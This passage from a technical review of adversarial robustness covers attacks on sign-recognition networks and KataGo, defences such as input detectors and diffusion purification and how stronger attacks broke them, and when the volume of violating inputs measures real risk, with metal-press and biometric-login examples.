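The tests show that a network can fail without making the car fail. That doesn't mean drivers are safe, because 6.67% is an average over attacks and an attacker would choose one that works. For one car's stop sign function, two of the six attacks worked every time. The tests also took place only on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

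### Rare positions in Go

The board game Go provides clearer evidence, because the rules determine who won every finished game, however unusual the positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won over 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at a strength far above the best humans, although the opponent itself loses to human amateurs.

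The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The failure was therefore very rare in ordinary play, but an opponent who knew of it could produce it in almost every game.

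Training on the rare positions didn't remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, after which the original opponent never won. Further training of that opponent, using 8% as much computation as the defence, brought its win rate back up to 92%. A version of KataGo that went through nine rounds of attack and defence lost 81% of games to a new opponent trained with less than 5% as much computation. Switching the network to a vision transformer did not help either.

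The positions in these games are unusual but legal, and an opponent can reach them by ordinary moves. Go is therefore strong evidence that rarity doesn't protect a system against an opponent, but it isn't evidence that it matters when a network fails on static. Tseng and colleagues note that large language models also fail on adversarial inputs. Some of these inputs are strings of text that mean nothing to a human reader.

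### Rejecting unnatural inputs

A system that may receive unnatural inputs could try to recognise and reject them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this is much easier when the attacker doesn't react to the defence, because the attacker's inputs then come from a fixed distribution and the defender can train a detector on samples from it. An attacker who knows the detector can search for inputs that pass it.

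Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors by designing attacks that took the detectors into account. Their work and a follow-up with Athalye showed that 18 proposed defences of various kinds were weaker than their inventors had reported. *Keep It Real* (2025) also concludes from the field's history that defences often look more robust than they are when nobody has tested them against strong attacks designed for them.

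An attacker may also want the system to reject an input. A login screen can safely reject a strange image, but a car that rejects an image of the road ahead still has to act.

If rejected inputs count as safe, a filter that accepts only a negligible share of the box also makes the violation fraction over the whole box meaningless. The fraction stays close to zero even if the classifier gets every accepted image wrong.

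### Projecting inputs back to the manifold

Another defence, called purification, changes the input instead of rejecting it. One version uses a diffusion model to add noise to the image and then remove it, which should return the image to the manifold before it is classified. The first report of this method, from 2022, gave an accuracy of 70.64% under attack on CIFAR-10.

Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that two groups later repeated the evaluation with better attacks and measured about 46% accuracy. Accuracy was 16.8% when the model's random choices were fixed so that the attacker could plan for them. A real attacker would not normally know those choices, so this figure is pessimistic, but it suggests that much of the protection comes from unpredictability. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024),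 which introduced the test with fixed randomness, concludes that these models evade attacks but cannot remove the perturbation.

Liu and Wei also checked whether purification brings an image closer to the original. An attack had moved CIFAR-10 images by about 1.1, and after purification they were between 2.8 and 3.6 away from the originals, depending on the version. Purification therefore doesn't work by moving images back toward their originals, but the purified images could still lie on the manifold, since each could be a different natural image. As a group, purified images did resemble clean ones more closely as measured by FID, but the versions with the closest resemblance were not consistently the most robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely reverse it.

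When its random choices are fixed, purification shrinks differences between inputs. It reduced the radius of a cloud of slightly altered copies of an image from 1.00 to 0.24. According to Liu and Wei's analysis, purification shrinks the differences that lead off the manifold and largely preserves those along it. Even an ideal purifier of this kind would therefore do little against on-manifold adversarial examples.

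Purification also has problems in new environments. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that diffusion purifiers lower a classifier's accuracy on images that differ slightly from the training data, particularly in colour. The purifier pulls images towards its training data, so it may remove the unusual features of a genuine scene.

*FlowPure* (2025) described the robustness of diffusion purification as often overestimated. The same year, Kassis and colleagues published DiffBreak, an attack on these purifiers. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran DiffBreak on CIFAR-10, and the two standard diffusion purifiers they tested fell to 0.0% accuracy. Two methods of their own, which repeatedly adjust the image to make it more probable under a diffusion model, kept 85% and 90% accuracy.

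Those results come from only 64 images, so the 90% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. In another test, with 128 images, the better method kept 87.5%. Without a component trained on examples of attacks, it kept only 71%, so part of its strength may depend on future attacks resembling past ones. Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the complete system, which earlier evaluations often didn't do, but they were testing their own method, and the original purifier also looked strong until other groups tested it.

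### Two networks for a metal press

The evidence from Go and road signs shows that rare inputs can cause failures that matter, but it doesn't show that the violation fraction measures those failures. An example with two imaginary networks illustrates why these are separate claims.

A camera films a metal press, and a network decides from each 32 by 32 colour image whether the press may close. The network must answer "stop" unless the image clearly shows an empty press. This property makes sense for every image in the box, including static. Both networks answer correctly on all proper photographs.

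Network A wrongly answers "close" when it is given static whose average brightness is above one half. Such images fill about half of the box. But the camera's cable uses a checksum to discard scrambled frames, so static never reaches the network.

Network B wrongly answers "close" only when every value in the image is 0 or 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The camera sends such black frames when its sensor fails. They make up

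$$\left(\frac{2}{256}\right)^{3072}\approx 10^{-6473}$$

of the box.

If the sensor fails twice a year, network B lets the press close without a working sensor twice a year, and network A never does. All these failures are off-manifold. An engineer who dismissed all off-manifold failures would overlook the black frames. One who compared violation fractions would install network B and might spend months repairing network A.

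The result changes if the press has a different cable. Suppose the camera encrypts its frames, there is no checksum, and one frame in a million is decrypted with the wrong key. The decrypted values are practically random, so the network receives uniform static. At 30 frames per second this happens about 0.11 times an hour, and network A outputs "close" in half of these cases, or about once every 18.5 hours. Network A's failure on static, which was harmless before, is now the more dangerous one, although the network and its violation fraction are the same.

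### Averages and worst cases

Adding attackers to the sum for an operational profile makes the difference explicit. Here $q_j$ is again how often condition $j$ occurs, such as normal use or a broken sensor, and $D_j$ is the distribution of inputs under it. Let $q_{\text{att}}$ be how often somebody attacks, and $s_{\text{att}}$ the probability that the attacker finds and delivers a violating input. Then

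$$\text{dangerous failures}=\sum_j q_j\,\Pr_{x\sim D_j}[\text{violation at }x]\;+\;q_{\text{att}}\,s_{\text{att}} .$$

A failure on unnatural inputs matters directly if it increases any term of this sum. The uniform violation fraction appears in the sum only if one of the distributions $D_j$ is uniform over the box. A failure that doesn't contribute to the sum can still indicate a wider weakness, since Salvatore and colleagues found that networks stable around static also tended to be stable around photographs.

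Gilmer and colleagues disagree about how the volume of errors affects attacks. The main text suggests that a classifier with a larger volume of errors should be easier to attack, provided the volume covers only inputs the attacker can produce. Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, replies in a separate subsection that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. His example is an attack that computes a single step from each image. The set of images it can produce has zero volume, yet for most undefended networks that set contains an error with very high probability.

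How much protection a small fraction of violations gives depends on the attacker. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs in a region are violations, an attacker who can only guess uniformly at random needs $1/p$ guesses on average to find one. An attacker who can compute the direction to a nearby error, or transfer an attack from a similar network, needs almost no guesses, so a small $p$ gives little protection against them.

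### Where volume is the right measure

Random guessing can be a practical attack on biometric logins. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) considers an attacker who bypasses the camera or touchscreen and sends numbers directly to the system. The system takes a list of features, each between 0 and 1, and answers "accept" or "reject". If the attacker sends uniformly random lists, each attempt's probability of success is exactly the share of the box of possible lists, by volume, that the system accepts.

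Their simplest example has one feature. The user's samples lie below 0.5, everyone else's lie above it, and the classifier's threshold is 0.5. The classifier makes no errors on real people's samples but accepts half of all random inputs.

They found the same gap in systems built from real data. They paired each of four kinds of biometric data (faces, voices, walking patterns and touchscreen swipes) with each of four kinds of classifier. One system had an error rate of 3% on real people and accepted 78% of random inputs, so an attacker would need 1.3 attempts on average. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the average share of the box that the system accepted was larger than its error rate on real people. The attack could also work on raw data, before the system extracts any features. One system with an error rate of 5% accepted 12% of random raw inputs.

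Adding suitable noise, labelled as not belonging to the user, to the training data reduced the accepted share of the feature box below the false acceptance rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, with little effect on accuracy. This removes a real attack on the login, because the attacker sends noise, but the repaired systems may still accept a good recording of the user's voice. In the CEDA experiment, a similar change in behaviour on noise left adversarial examples as effective as before.

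The other natural use of uniform violation volume is for random sensor corruption, but only some faults produce inputs that are close to uniform. A frame decrypted with the wrong key is uniform over the whole box, and fine electronic noise can resemble a uniform sample from a small box. A black frame, a frozen picture and an image taken through a dirty lens resemble neither.

Suppose a fault scrambles one row of a 32 by 32 colour image. Each row has 96 values, so every photograph has at most $32\cdot256^{96}\approx 10^{233}$ scrambled versions. Nine in ten CIFAR-10 photographs fit into $10^{-2589}$ of the box, so all their scrambled versions together fill at most about $10^{-2356}$ of it, and uniform sampling would almost never produce one. An engineer can measure the failure rate directly by scrambling rows of real photographs at random, which samples from the right $D_j$.

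For frames that really are uniform static, testing a few hundred random images would usually be enough to tell whether the violation fraction is close to 0 or to 1.
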